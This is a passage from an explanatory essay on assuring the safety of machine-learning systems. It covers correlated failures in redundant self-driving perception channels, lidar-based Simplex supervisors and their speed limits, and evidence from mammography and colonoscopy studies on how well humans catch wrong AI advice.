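*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) proposes a useful measure for such cases, which divides the improvement from voting by the improvement expected if the channels failed independently. In the earlier three-channel example, voting was expected to lower the failure probability from 0.6% to 0.011% but lowered it only to 0.50%, so it delivered about 17% of the expected improvement.

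### Can carmakers multiply camera and radar failures?

Channels that use different sensors should be more likely to fail in different situations. For example, low sun can blind a camera while a radar still measures distances correctly. Gottschalk and colleagues imitated different sensors by showing each network a three-dimensional digit from a different side. This reduced the correlation more than changing the networks did, but the channels were still far from independent.

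Mobileye builds one subsystem that uses only cameras and another that uses only radar and lidar. Each detects all the objects around the car and can drive the car on its own. According to Mobileye, the probability that the whole system misses a critical object is the product of the two subsystems' probabilities of missing it. Mobileye's *True Redundancy* estimates that validation therefore takes tens of thousands of hours of data, instead of hundreds of millions for a system that merges the sensor data first.

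The rule of three gives figures of the same size. About 30,000 failure-free hours support a claim that one subsystem fails less than once in 10,000 hours. If multiplying the failure rates were valid, two such subsystems would both fail in the same hour less than once in 100 million hours. Showing that directly would take 300 million failure-free hours. Labelling the data is also expensive. For their most favourable case, Gottschalk and colleagues estimated that direct proof of better-than-human perception would need 1.5 trillion labelled images, costing over a trillion euros.

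The saving depends on independence. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), by Mobileye's researchers, uses a weaker assumption called one-sided independence, which allows joint failures to exceed the product by a limited factor. It also recognises that fog, rain and snow affect both cameras and lidar. Suppose each subsystem fails once in 10,000 hours on average, but half of its failures occur in the foggiest 1% of hours. In those hours each fails with probability 0.005, and the overall probability that both fail in the same hour is

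0.01 × 0.005² + 0.99 × 0.00005² ≈ 2.5 × 10⁻⁷

This is 25 times the product. Testers could look for this effect by analysing fog separately, but they would also have to find every other condition that affects both subsystems. Checking for rare joint failures takes as much testing as the multiplication was supposed to save. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify independence where the required failure rates are extremely low.

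Causes other than weather can also make both channels fail together. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes calibration faults that shift the measured positions of objects while every sensor appears to work normally, and software faults that freeze or delay data before the car combines them. In an article carried by MacSurfer, the analyst Sam Abuelsamid objects that combining systems multiplies the potential failure modes. The code that combines the two sets of detections can lose a pedestrian whom both subsystems detected.

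Mobileye's arrangement still has an advantage over merging the sensor data early. Each subsystem produces its own complete list of objects, so testers can compare the lists and look for cases that one subsystem got wrong. They can then measure how often the other subsystem got the same cases wrong, instead of assuming a rate.

### What should the system do when channels disagree?

With two channels, designers can make the car brake if either one detects an obstacle. The car then misses only the obstacles that both channels miss, but it also brakes for false alarms from either channel. If each channel triggers unnecessary braking once in 1,000 hours, the car brakes unnecessarily about once in 500 hours. Requiring both channels to agree before braking reduces false alarms, but then a miss by either channel is enough to cause an accident.

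If the two channels only compare answers, a disagreement shows that something is wrong but not which channel is at fault, so the system can do little except go to a safe state. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that switched its signals to red when two programs disagreed, and an Airbus A310 slat and flap control that disconnected after a set delay. Amnon Shashua, Mobileye's chief executive, argues that a car with two subsystems can continue safely if one fails. That is plausible if a camera goes dead, because the car can identify the fault. But if the camera subsystem reports a clear road and the radar subsystem reports an obstacle, the car has to treat the obstacle as real or find further evidence.

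A majority vote among three channels tolerates one wrong answer, but two wrong channels can outvote the right one. For example, two camera networks might both miss a pedestrian in a dark coat whom the lidar channel detects. By the three-channel formula, if 80% of models get an input wrong, a majority vote gets it wrong 90% of the time. A designer who adds channels mainly to avoid missing people should therefore let any one of them trigger braking, if the resulting false-alarm rate is acceptable. Littlewood and Miller found no simple rule for choosing the best mix of designs when two out of three channels must be right. Littlewood and colleagues add that, under such voting, three diverse channels can even be worse than three identical copies.

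Voting on detections also requires software that decides which boxes refer to the same object. Nagao and Machida tested three rules, keeping an object if any, at least half, or all of the channels detected it. They scored the combined output by mean average precision, a standard measure of detection accuracy from 0 to 1. One network on one camera scored 0.522. Four different networks scored 0.609 when at least half had to agree, but five networks scored only 0.410 when all had to agree. With five cameras, every rule scored below 0.4, even though it was more common than before for at least one channel to be right. The cameras were offset, so objects appeared in different places in their views or were hidden in some of them.

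Combining driving commands is harder still. If one channel steers left around a stationary lorry and another steers right, both may be correct, but the average of the two commands steers the vehicle into the lorry, so the voter has to select one complete plan.

### What improvement can engineers defend?

When either channel can trigger the safe action, the second channel works like a monitor with a diagnostic coverage of 1 − β. Different networks on the same camera seem to have a β of roughly one half, judging by the correlation of 0.60 in one study and the drop from 19.4% to 9.6% in the other. Adding a second network would therefore roughly halve the rate of dangerous failures, which is useful but much less than the factor of ten between one SIL and the next.

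A factor of ten, which requires a β below 10%, is a reasonable goal for channels with different sensors. By the rule of three, demonstrating a factor of ten requires about 30 independent dangerous failures of the first channel, all handled correctly by the second. A factor of 100 requires about 300. If the first channel fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours, collecting 30 failures takes 300,000 hours and collecting 300 takes three million, both far more than the tens of thousands of hours in Mobileye's estimate.

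ISO/IEC suggests using simulation to demonstrate that redundant networks have no common-cause failures. Simulation can produce failures faster, but it can rule out only the common causes that its developers included. If a simulator adds fog to the camera images without also weakening the lidar signals, for example, the two channels will appear more independent than they are. As with a monitor's coverage, engineers have to measure β again after developers retrain either network.

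If engineers have measured their joint failures, two learned channels with different sensors could therefore support a claim about one SIL higher than either could alone, which might mean SIL 2 instead of SIL 1. Without those measurements, engineers can defend only the claim that the better channel supports by itself. Where a simple conventional channel can do the job, pairing it with a learned one supports a stronger claim, because the simple channel may have no faults.

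## What happens when the supervisor itself depends on perception?

A simple channel can have faultless rules, but on an open road those rules are useful only if it knows where everything is. The vehicle in the earlier braking example, travelling at 20 metres per second, must brake at least 43.3 metres before an obstacle. Suppose its supervisor first detects the obstacle at 30 metres. The vehicle covers 10 metres before the brakes act, which leaves 20 metres for braking at 6 m/s²:

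impact speed = √(20² − 2 × 6 × 20) = √160 ≈ 12.6 metres per second

That is about 46 kilometres per hour. If the supervisor never detects the obstacle, the braking rule remains satisfied until the vehicle hits the obstacle at full speed.

### Shared or separate perception

Engineers can let the supervisor use the learned channel's list of objects, or they can give it its own sensors and software. If it uses the shared list, it can't detect objects the learned channel missed, so it can catch only bad decisions about objects on the list. Suppose 60% of dangerous commands come from missed objects and 40% from poor planning. Even a perfect check of the plan against the shared list would then have only 40% coverage. The delivery vehicle in the basic sum needed 99.91% coverage for SIL 2, so sharing perception would rule out SIL 2 if one dangerous command in 1,000 came from a missed object.

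Separate sensing avoids this problem, but sensing that is simple enough to verify usually reveals less and so causes more unnecessary stops.

*Model-Centered Assurance For Autonomous Systems* (Jha, Rushby and Shankar, 2020) describes this dilemma for two kinds of monitor. An independent monitor has its own sensors and acts at the last second, like the automatic emergency braking in ordinary cars. Engineers can build it from conventional software, and Jha and colleagues endorse it for emergency protection and for checking that the car is within its operational design domain. However, it has no access to the car's plan, so it can do harm. For example, if the car moves over to give a cyclist more room, an independent lane-keeping monitor could steer it back towards the cyclist.

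An integrated monitor checks the planned path several steps ahead, so it needs a model of the surroundings almost as detailed as the main system's. If conventional software could build such a model, the main system could use that software too. A conventional monitor is therefore likely to be less accurate and raise false alarms. If the monitor uses machine learning instead, engineers still have to assure a learned component. Jha and colleagues also expect a second learned system to receive less development and testing than the main one, which would make it less capable and less trustworthy.

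This is a good argument against building a second detailed model, but by the basic calculation, a cruder monitor is still useful if it catches most of what the main system misses.

Fenn and colleagues found that adaptive value overriding is circular, because assuring perception requires perception that is already assured. The same problem affects any supervisor that has to interpret a scene before it can act. They add that inputs which resemble the training data but still make the network fail are hard to monitor for, because the monitor's designers did not know about them.

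### Assuring one shared model of the world

Jha and colleagues let the monitor share all or most of the main system's perception, and concentrate the safety evidence on the resulting model of the world. The model has to be "safely approximate", meaning that any action that is safe in the model is also safe in reality. For example, it must include every pedestrian who is present, though it may also include some who aren't.

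Perception software normally works from sensor data to objects. Jha and colleagues reverse this by having the model predict what each sensor will report next and the sensor's software return the prediction error. If the model contains a van 40 metres ahead and the car is closing on it at 5 metres per second, the van should be at 39.5 metres a tenth of a second later. A small error leads to a routine update, but a large one counts as a surprise and triggers slower reasoning software, which works out whether the sensor, its interpretation or the model is wrong.

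For example, a camera network might suddenly report a bicycle because the car is now close enough to detect a bicycle painted on the back of the van. The model predicted a van, and the software has a rule that bicycles are not allowed on the motorway, so it keeps the van classification. *A Safety Assurable Human-Inspired Perception Architecture* (2022) suggests that ambiguous and unfamiliar images should also trigger this closer check.

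Checking for consistency over time works well for objects that jump, flicker or vanish, but fails for objects the system never detects. Jha and colleagues give the example of a system that is blind to red cars. Its model contains no red cars, so it predicts none, and the sensors confirm the prediction every time.

They propose to find such faults by driving a few million miles in simulation and comparing the system's model with the simulated world. At 30 miles per hour, three million miles take 100,000 hours. By the rule of three, finding no failures in that time shows only that such a fault causes fewer than one failure in about 33,000 hours. If the network never detects a certain type of pedestrian, and that type appears less often than this, both the simulation and the prediction errors could fail to reveal the fault.

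Responding to a surprise also takes time. When a sensor seems to have a brief glitch, Jha and colleagues would freeze or extrapolate the affected values for a few frames. If the surprise was actually a pedestrian stepping into the road, waiting three frames at ten per second delays the response by 0.3 seconds. A car moving at 20 metres per second travels 6 metres in that time, and the braking distance has to include them.

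Jha and colleagues argue that mistakes in the slower reasoning cannot make the model less safe, because the reasoning only makes the model more cautious. That is true when the reasoning adds objects that might be there, but not in the bicycle example, where it overrules a detection and would relabel a cyclist who had strayed onto the motorway as a van. The proposal is conceptual, with no mathematics or case study, so nobody can yet say how many missed objects it would reveal.

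### Supervising only what lidar can measure

A supervisor can avoid an obstacle without recognising what it is. In *Perception Simplex*, Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) limit its task to detecting any solid obstacle in the vehicle's path that the learned system has missed. It must estimate how far away the obstacle is and how much of the road it blocks, but it doesn't have to tell a lorry from a pedestrian. Overestimating the distance is dangerous, whereas underestimating it only causes unnecessary braking. Bansal and colleagues chose this task because, in four fatal collisions with published investigation reports, the driving system had failed to detect an obstacle or had disregarded it.

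Their supervisor uses Depth Clustering, a conventional program that separates obstacles from the ground in lidar data. A lidar has a vertical stack of lasers, and the program works upwards through the points they measure in each direction. On a flat road, the line between two neighbouring points has a slope of zero. If the next beam hits the back of a car half a metre further on and 0.3 metres above the road, the slope jumps to 31°. The program treats any jump of more than 10° as an obstacle.

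Because the rule is explicit, engineers can calculate what it will detect. A low, distant obstacle can fit between two lidar beams, so the smallest height the program is certain to detect generally rises with distance. *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (2022), an earlier paper by the same group, proves this relationship. For the lidar on test cars from Waymo, the driverless-taxi company, this height stays below half a metre at every distance up to 75 metres.

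The proof depends on several conditions:

- Every beam that hits something solid must return a measurable signal. Fog, rain and smoke can prevent this, as can very reflective, absorbent or transparent surfaces.
- The obstacle must be wide enough for a beam to hit it, which means about 17 centimetres at 75 metres.
- At least one beam must hit the ground in front of the obstacle. On Waymo's cars this excludes anything within 6.7 metres of the main lidar, so the space close to the car needs extra sensors.

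To guarantee that the car stops in time, the obstacle must also be stationary or moving away, and the car must keep to a speed limit. If the car has a distance D in which to stop, brakes at a rate a and takes a time L to respond, the limit is

v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

In a simulation with obstacles at least 0.75 metres high, braking at 7.5 m/s² and a response time of 0.01 seconds, the limit was 17.71 metres per second. This implies a D of only about 21 metres, although the lidar's range was 100 metres. The response time was optimistic, since the supervisor's worst measured computing time was nearly 0.05 seconds and real brakes add further delay.

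Bansal and colleagues estimate that haze cuts a lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog cuts it to a hundredth. With a more realistic response time of half a second, the formula gives the following limits.

| Lidar and weather | Distance available for stopping | Speed limit |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's lidar, clear air | 75 m | 30 m/s (108 km/h) |
| Simulated lidar, clear air | 21 m | 14.4 m/s (52 km/h) |
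| Simulated lidar, haze | 10 m | 9.1 m/s (33 km/h) |
| Waymo's lidar, haze | 7.5 m | 7.5 m/s (27 km/h) |
| Either lidar, dense fog | No beam reaches the ground | No guarantee at any speed |

*Verifiable Obstacle Detection* tested the program on recordings from 16 of Waymo's clear-weather drives, which contained 7,565 labelled obstacles at risk of a collision. An automatic comparison accepted 7,402 detections and left 163 doubtful cases, which the researchers examined by hand. In 153 of these, the label was larger than the object or misplaced, and in the other ten, the program had split one vehicle into two. The researchers concluded that the program had missed none of the obstacles.

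This is a good result for a program with no learned parts, but the frames are not independent, because the same obstacle appears in many successive ones. If each drive counts as one independent trial, 16 successes show only that the program misses an obstacle in fewer than about 17% of drives. Most of the confidence therefore has to come from the proof, which covers only the separation of obstacles from the ground. Later steps group the points and filter out false detections, and a fault in either step could still remove a real obstacle.

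In the simulation, Bansal and colleagues hid a stationary vehicle from the learned system and tested the supervised car at speeds from 5 to 40 metres per second. Its outcomes matched those of a car that braked from the first moment when it was below the speed limit, but it crashed more often above that limit.

The supervisor reacts only to obstacles that the learned system has missed. If a deer jumps into the road and the learned system doesn't detect it, the supervisor brakes. Once the learned system detects the deer, the supervisor releases the brakes, even if the car then hits the deer. Bansal and colleagues defend this by arguing that hitting the deer may be better than swerving into another car, and that the supervisor cannot determine which is worse. The supervisor also gives no protection when the learned system detects a pedestrian but plans a path that would hit them.

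### What simple sensing costs

Lidar alone does not show which lane an obstacle is in, so a supervisor that relies on it may brake for a car parked beside the vehicle's path. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) tested this in the driving simulator CARLA, again hiding the obstacle from the learned system. It compared a supervisor that used only lidar with one that also used the learned system's lane detection. The supervisor with lane detection braked for obstacles in the car's own lane but only released the accelerator for those in the next lane.

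| | Learned system alone | Lidar supervisor | Lidar supervisor with learned lane detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle in the car's lane: runs with a collision | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Obstacle in the next lane: routes completed | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The lane information made the supervisor much more usable, but it also brought learned perception back into the safety function. The paper assumes that the lane information is correct, and compares this to assuming that the brakes work. The comparison is weak because engineers can test brakes against a specification and count their failures, while lane detection has all the verification problems of other learned components.

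The paper also treats lane detection as independent of obstacle detection because neither uses the other's output. In the test, however, one end-to-end model produced both from the same cameras and lidar. Glare or an unfamiliar road layout could make both wrong at once.

Let f₁ be the probability that a lane error causes an accident by itself, f₂ the probability that an uncorrected missed obstacle causes one, and f₃ the probability that the lane error misleads the supervisor. By the paper's formulas, when both errors occur, the probability of an accident is f₁ with the lidar-only supervisor and f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ with one that also uses the lane information. The paper calls the difference marginal, but its size depends on the three probabilities. If f₁ is 0.1, f₂ is 0.5 and f₃ is 0.8, using the lane information raises the probability of an accident from 0.1 to 0.46, compared with 0.55 with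 no supervisor.

Passing information from the supervisor to the planner is safer than the reverse, because the supervisor checks any path the planner proposes before accepting it, so a bad proposal leads only to a stop. In a separate test, the supervisor told the planner where the hidden obstacle was and let the planner propose a new path, with braking as a fallback. The car completed 29 of 39 routes.

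### Reducing what the supervisor has to perceive

Another precaution is to treat any space that the sensors cannot check as occupied. If a hedge on a bend hides the road beyond 15 metres, the vehicle in the braking example would have to slow to 10.7 metres per second to be able to stop for a stationary obstacle just out of sight. If a pedestrian could step out from behind a van 5 metres ahead, it would have to slow to 5.3 metres per second. On a street lined with parked vans, the vehicle could hardly move, because a pedestrian could always step out from a nearer gap.

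Jha and colleagues relax the rule by adding "ghosts" to the model, objects that each have a low probability of being in the hidden space. The planner avoids committing to a path that would be dangerous if a ghost turned out to be real. Designers must decide how likely a ghost is and how fast it could emerge, and the car's sensors cannot confirm those assumptions.

The system also has to keep track of which space is unknown. A lidar beam that returns from the road 30 metres ahead shows that nothing solid is in between, but one that doesn't return could have gone into the open sky or hit a dark coat, so the space along its path remains unknown. A neural network that processes camera images may miss the person in the coat and label the same space as free road, and the system would then not treat that space as unknown.

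Maps help with anything that stays in place, which is why the F-16's ground-collision system needs no perception. A car's supervisor can use a map to check that it is on a permitted road, or to recognise that an object overhead is a known bridge. It could also check its lidar against the map. If the lidar no longer registers a wall that the map puts 60 metres away, haze or dirt has probably reduced its range. But a map cannot show a pedestrian, or a skip put out that morning. The car must also know its own position accurately to use the map, because a one-metre error in position shifts every kerb by one metre.

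Fixed sensors can cover places that the vehicle's own sensors cannot. For example, a radar on a pole at a blind junction could report approaching traffic. The light curtain that stopped the humanoid robot in the earlier example worked on the same principle. The vehicle must treat a lost signal as a warning, because otherwise a broken radar would look like an empty road. Fixed sensors protect only the places where they are installed, so they suit factories, ports and fixed bus routes better than a whole city.

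Finally, designers can restrict the operational design domain until simple measurements are enough. Bansal and colleagues suggest motorways with a barrier between the directions, because their guarantee also covers obstacles that are moving away. The lidar has to support motorway speeds. The simulated one allowed at most 64 kilometres per hour, which is too slow, while Waymo's could allow over 100 in clear air. The guarantee would still not cover a car that skids across from the next lane.

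A restriction works only if the vehicle can tell when it no longer applies. Position is easy to check, but weather and sensor quality are harder. The delivery vehicle that Aniculaesei and colleagues tested measures the sharpness of its camera images and makes an emergency stop if they are too blurred. This check can detect a dirty lens, but it can't detect when the network overlooks a person in a sharp image.

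### Learned planners with a classical safety stack

Many recent driving systems are end-to-end models, which turn sensor data directly into a planned path. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of these models, predicts that practical versions will need something that monitors or limits the learned planner while the car is driving. It finds that the public evidence of their safety is still mainly benchmark results rather than formal guarantees. Research published in 2026 pairs these models with conventional software in two ways, which differ mainly in where that software gets its information.

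*Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) tests conventional planners that use a learned system's own perception. The learned system, an end-to-end model called UniAD, crashed in two thirds of the scenarios in a photorealistic simulator. The study left UniAD's perception unchanged and replaced its planner with each of sixteen textbook planners in turn. Nine drove better than the learned planner. The paper also cites an earlier test in which a simple braking rule, applied to UniAD's detections, scored higher than UniAD's planner.

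A supervisor that shares the system's perception can therefore still be useful, because some crashes happen even though the system has detected the obstacle. But none of the sixteen planners could avoid an object that UniAD's perception had missed. UniAD is a research model with a high crash rate. In a mature system with a better planner, missed objects might cause a larger share of the remaining crashes, and a supervisor with shared perception would then prevent a smaller share of them.

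*Synergistic Simplex* uses the other arrangement, in which conventional software does its own lidar processing and supervises an end-to-end model called TransFuser++. The software catches missed obstacles but does not correct planning mistakes. The two arrangements could be combined, with one conventional check comparing the plan against the objects the learned system detected and a separate lidar check looking for solid objects it missed. If the learned system used the same lidar, a dirty or badly aligned sensor could defeat both checks at once. *Synergistic Simplex* excludes sensor failures from its guarantee.

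### Which hazards can an independent measurement cover?

How much a supervisor can do without learned perception depends on the hazard.

| Hazard | What conventional sensing can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hitting a stationary solid object above a set height, in clear air | Its distance and width | Whether stopping is necessary |
| Leaving a permitted area | The vehicle's position on a map | Changes since the map was made |
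| Hitting a pedestrian who is about to cross | The person's position and present speed | Where the person will go next |
| Hitting someone hidden behind a van | That the space is hidden | Whether anyone is there |
| Disobeying a police officer's signal | That something person-sized is in the road | What the gesture means, and whether the person is an officer |
| Driving into a closed road | Any solid barrier | The meaning of a sign or a strip of tape |

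An independent conventional measurement exists for the first two hazards, so engineers can specify the supervisor, calculate what it will detect and test it by established methods. Learned perception is then needed only to avoid unnecessary stops.

For the pedestrian and the hidden person, the supervisor can measure only part of the hazard and has to make an assumption about the rest. From 20 metres per second, the vehicle in the braking example takes 3.8 seconds to stop, and a person moving at 2 metres per second covers 7.7 metres in that time. A supervisor that allowed for every possible movement would brake for anyone within 7.7 metres of the vehicle's path, so on a city street it would brake almost constantly. When the vehicle is travelling at 5 metres per second, the distance falls to 2.7 metres. Driving slowly therefore lets the supervisor rely more on measurement and less on predicting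 what people will do.

The last two hazards depend only on what the scene means. Distance and speed measurements can't distinguish an officer waving traffic to a halt from a pedestrian waving to a friend. A road that workers have taped off because the concrete is still wet appears flat and clear in lidar data. A conventional supervisor can keep the car from hitting the officer but can't make it obey the signal. Designers can avoid some of these situations by sending closures to the car electronically or by keeping it on private roads. Otherwise they have to trust the learned channel's interpretation or ask a person. Aniculaesei and colleagues rely on people for their delivery vehicle. After an emergency stop, only a safety driver can release the brakes, and a remote driver has to judge the scene from the vehicle's own camera and lidar data.

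## How good a safety barrier is a human who receives AI advice?

When the learned channel only recommends or warns, the decision stays with a human, who can understand a police officer's gesture or a taped-off road. This seems to avoid the need for trustworthy learned perception, but the integrity that designers can claim for the arrangement depends on how often the human notices wrong advice.

"Human in the loop" can describe several different jobs. Suppose a chemical reactor can overheat, and a neural network predicts its temperature.

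- In a second check, the operator reads the instruments and decides whether to add coolant, and only then sees the network's prediction.
- In approval, the network proposes a coolant setting and the operator accepts or rejects it.
- In watching, the network sets the coolant itself and the operator steps in if something looks wrong.

When the operator acts as a second check, the operator and the network each form a judgement, and both have to miss the danger for it to go undetected. An operator who approves the network's decisions starts from its answer, while one who only watches may have nothing to do for months.

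TR 5469 assigns usage level A2 to AI that is part of a safety-related system but cannot make its decisions automatically. In the Bureau of Indian Standards text, class II AI at this level still needs an appropriate set of requirements, so putting a person between the network and the coolant valve doesn't remove the need for evidence about the network.

### What process plants credit an operator with

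Chemical plants have long relied on people responding to alarms. IEC 61511, the process industry's version of IEC 61508, governs how much risk reduction they can claim for this. *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, treats the alarm as a low-integrity function if the plant claims that the response reduces risk by a factor of up to ten. For larger claims, the guidance treats the operator as part of a safety instrumented system, to which IEC 61511 applies in full. A factor of ten means one failure in ten demands, which is just short of SIL 1.

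The claim covers the sensor, the alarm, the operator's response and the valve that the operator closes. HSE's guidance does not give a reliability for the operator, so the company running the plant has to establish it.

*Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Critical Process Deviations* (Bridges, 2017) sets out when an operator counts as a barrier in layer-of-protection analysis, a method for checking that a plant has enough independent barriers against each accident. No single failure may disable both the operator's response and another barrier. Operators also get no credit for correcting an event their own mistake started, because the tiredness or poor training behind the mistake is probably still present. By this rule, an operator who approved a bad coolant setting could not count as the barrier that corrects it.

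The operator must also have enough time. Bridges recommends that diagnosis, action and getting out of danger take no more than half the time available before the accident. The operator should have more than five minutes to respond from the control room, or more than ten if they have to go out into the plant. Each alarm needs a written troubleshooting guide, and operators need enough practice to bring their failure probability below 0.1. This may take one drill per operator per alarm every year.

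By the rule of three, showing a failure probability below 0.1 takes about 30 drills without a failure. At one drill per operator per year, this would take one operator 30 years, or a crew of 30 one year if its members are about equally good. Bridges would let a plant switch after the first year or two to expert judgement, which is much weaker evidence than drills.

If a neural network raises the alarm, its misses count as failures of the barrier, as a monitor's misses do in the basic calculation. If the network misses 5% of dangerous events and the operator fails to respond to 5% of alarms, the probability of failure is 9.75%, just low enough to claim a tenfold risk reduction. If the network misses 10%, the barrier achieves that reduction only if the operator responds correctly to every alarm.

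The credit also assumes that something prompts the operator to act. A conventional high-temperature alarm sounds whether the cause is a stuck valve or a bad decision. When a network gives wrong advice, there is usually no alarm, and the advice looks the same as correct advice.

### What people do with wrong advice

Some of the clearest measurements come from radiologists reading mammograms (breast X-rays). In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

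| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the advice was right | Correct ratings when the advice was wrong | Factor by which they reduced wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 1.2 |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 1.3 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 1.8 |

The last column treats each wrong suggestion as a demand on the radiologist. The very experienced group failed on 54.5% of these demands, so they reduced the number of errors by a factor of 1/0.545, or about 1.8. This measure is harsh because a rating one step from the correct one counts as a failure even if it would not have changed the patient's treatment. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, notes that the AI was simulated, so the figures may not carry over directly to practice. Radiologists might also behave differently with a system that is wrong less often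 than 12 times in 40.

Dratsch and colleagues attribute the effect to automation bias, the tendency to favour suggestions from an automated system. Their study included no readings without advice, so it can't show how many of the mistakes the radiologists would have made anyway.

A study published in July 2026 made that comparison with a commercial AI product. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that ten readers examined the same cases without AI and then, six weeks later, with it. When the AI had missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience, according to the study team's conference abstract, *Automation bias in action*, by Taib, Partridge and colleagues.

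The advice itself therefore makes the human more likely to fail when the AI does. Suppose that the AI misses 10% of cancers. If readers never saw its output, they would miss 29% of those cancers, so both would miss

0.10 × 0.29 = 2.9% of all cancers

If readers see the output first, they miss 61% of them, and the figure becomes

0.10 × 0.61 = 6.1%

The lower figure already accounts for cancers that are hard for both to detect, and showing the advice doubles it. The study was a pilot with only 14 missed cancers, so the exact ratio is uncertain, but the effect is in the same direction as in the study by Dratsch and colleagues.

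Experience seems to protect people better against false alarms than against misses. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans with and without AI. False AI findings reduced the share of scans that inexperienced readers called normal from 63% to 23%, but had no effect on very experienced readers, who called 63% normal either way. The readers in the July 2026 study also coped well with false alarms, and judged those cases correctly more often with AI (39%) than without it (21%). A reader can inspect the location of a false alarm and reject it, but a miss leaves no mark on the image to check. Misses are usually the more dangerous error for a safety function.

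### Why AI can help overall while people check it badly

AI advice has also improved screening in large trials. In the Swedish MASAI trial of about 106,000 women, radiologists used AI to screen half of the women's mammograms. According to Lund University, the AI marked suspicious areas and sorted the images by risk, so that one radiologist read the lower-risk images and two read the rest. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every image without AI.

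*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the comparison group, while the reading workload fell by 44%. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the final results, which cover interval cancers, those that come to light between one screening and the next. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, according to HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026). The trial showed that AI-supported screening was no worse on this measure, but the 12% reduction was not statistically significant.

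These results are compatible with the reader experiments. Suppose an AI marks 900 of 1,000 cancers. If the absence of a mark lowers the readers' sensitivity on the 100 it misses from 71% to 39%, they find 32 fewer of those cancers. They make up for this if the marks help them find 32 more of the other 900, an improvement of only 3.6 percentage points. Radiologists using AI can therefore find more cancers in total while becoming worse at catching the AI's mistakes.

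The total matters to a hospital, but a safety engineer who wants to credit the human as a barrier against the AI needs to know the share of the AI's dangerous errors that the human corrects, which MASAI was not designed to measure. Its reduction in interval cancers was also only a factor of about 1.14, although some of those cancers were probably either too small to see at screening or not yet present.

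### Watching an automatic system

Someone watching an automatic system has to notice the problem, understand it and act, often within seconds. Suppose a stationary obstacle comes into view 75 metres ahead of the vehicle from the earlier braking example, which is travelling at 20 metres per second. The vehicle needs 43.3 metres to stop once someone presses the brake, so the driver has

(75 − 43.3) / 20 ≈ 1.6 seconds

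to see the obstacle, realise that the automation is not going to brake, and press the pedal. A driver who was already braking in their mind might manage this, but one who first has to look up from a screen probably would not. The five minutes that Bridges recommends for a control room would correspond to six kilometres of road.

It is also reasonable for a driver to wait briefly to see whether the automation will respond, because it nearly always does. A driver who braked at every obstacle before the automation could react would in effect be driving the car. However, the car travels 10 metres during each half-second of waiting.

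Rare failures make the task harder still, because people miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. If the learned channel gives a dangerous command once in 1,000 hours, a driver who works 40 hours a week meets one about every 25 weeks. If developers improve the channel tenfold, that becomes about every five years. In Diagnostic Imaging (2025), the Harvard researcher Jeremy Wolfe explains that the rarer cancer is among the images, the more often people miss it. About 0.4% of women screened in North America have cancer, and if AI removed half of the images without removing any cancers, the share would rise only to 0.8%.

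A watcher's coverage will therefore probably fall as the network improves, much as the lidar supervisor's did when Terrosi and colleagues retrained their driving network. An inattentive test operator was the last barrier in the fatal Uber collision of 2018.

The human may also lack the information to disagree. If dirt on the delivery vehicle's lens hides a pedestrian, the remote driver can't see the pedestrian either. A reactor operator who reads the same faulty temperature sensor as the network will find the network's advice sensible. Bridges' independence condition would rule out credit in both cases, because one failure disables both the learned channel and the human.

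### Does routine use of AI erode skill?

The human is also the backup when the AI is switched off or fails, and a person who rarely does the task unaided may become worse at it. The best-known evidence is Budzyń and colleagues' 2025 study of colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the study found that doctors working without AI detected at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of examinations before the clinics introduced AI and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so differences in patients or workload between the two periods may explain part of the drop.

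*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) tested the question prospectively at three Norwegian clinics. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases, before they had AI, while they had it, and after the researchers took it away. The outcome was the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

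| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change between the first and last phases in either group, so the doctors had neither learned from the AI nor lost skill.

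This weakens the case that AI use deskills doctors but doesn't settle the question. For the inexperienced group, the 95% confidence interval still allows a fall from 31.9% to about 27%, and three of those seven doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. For the experienced group, the interval just excludes a relative drop as large as the one Budzyń and colleagues found. The doctors averaged only about 130 examinations each with AI, and years of daily use might have a different effect. A plant or hospital that counts on people as a backup should therefore keep measuring their unaided performance, as process plants already do in their yearly drills.

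### Independent first reading and other remedies

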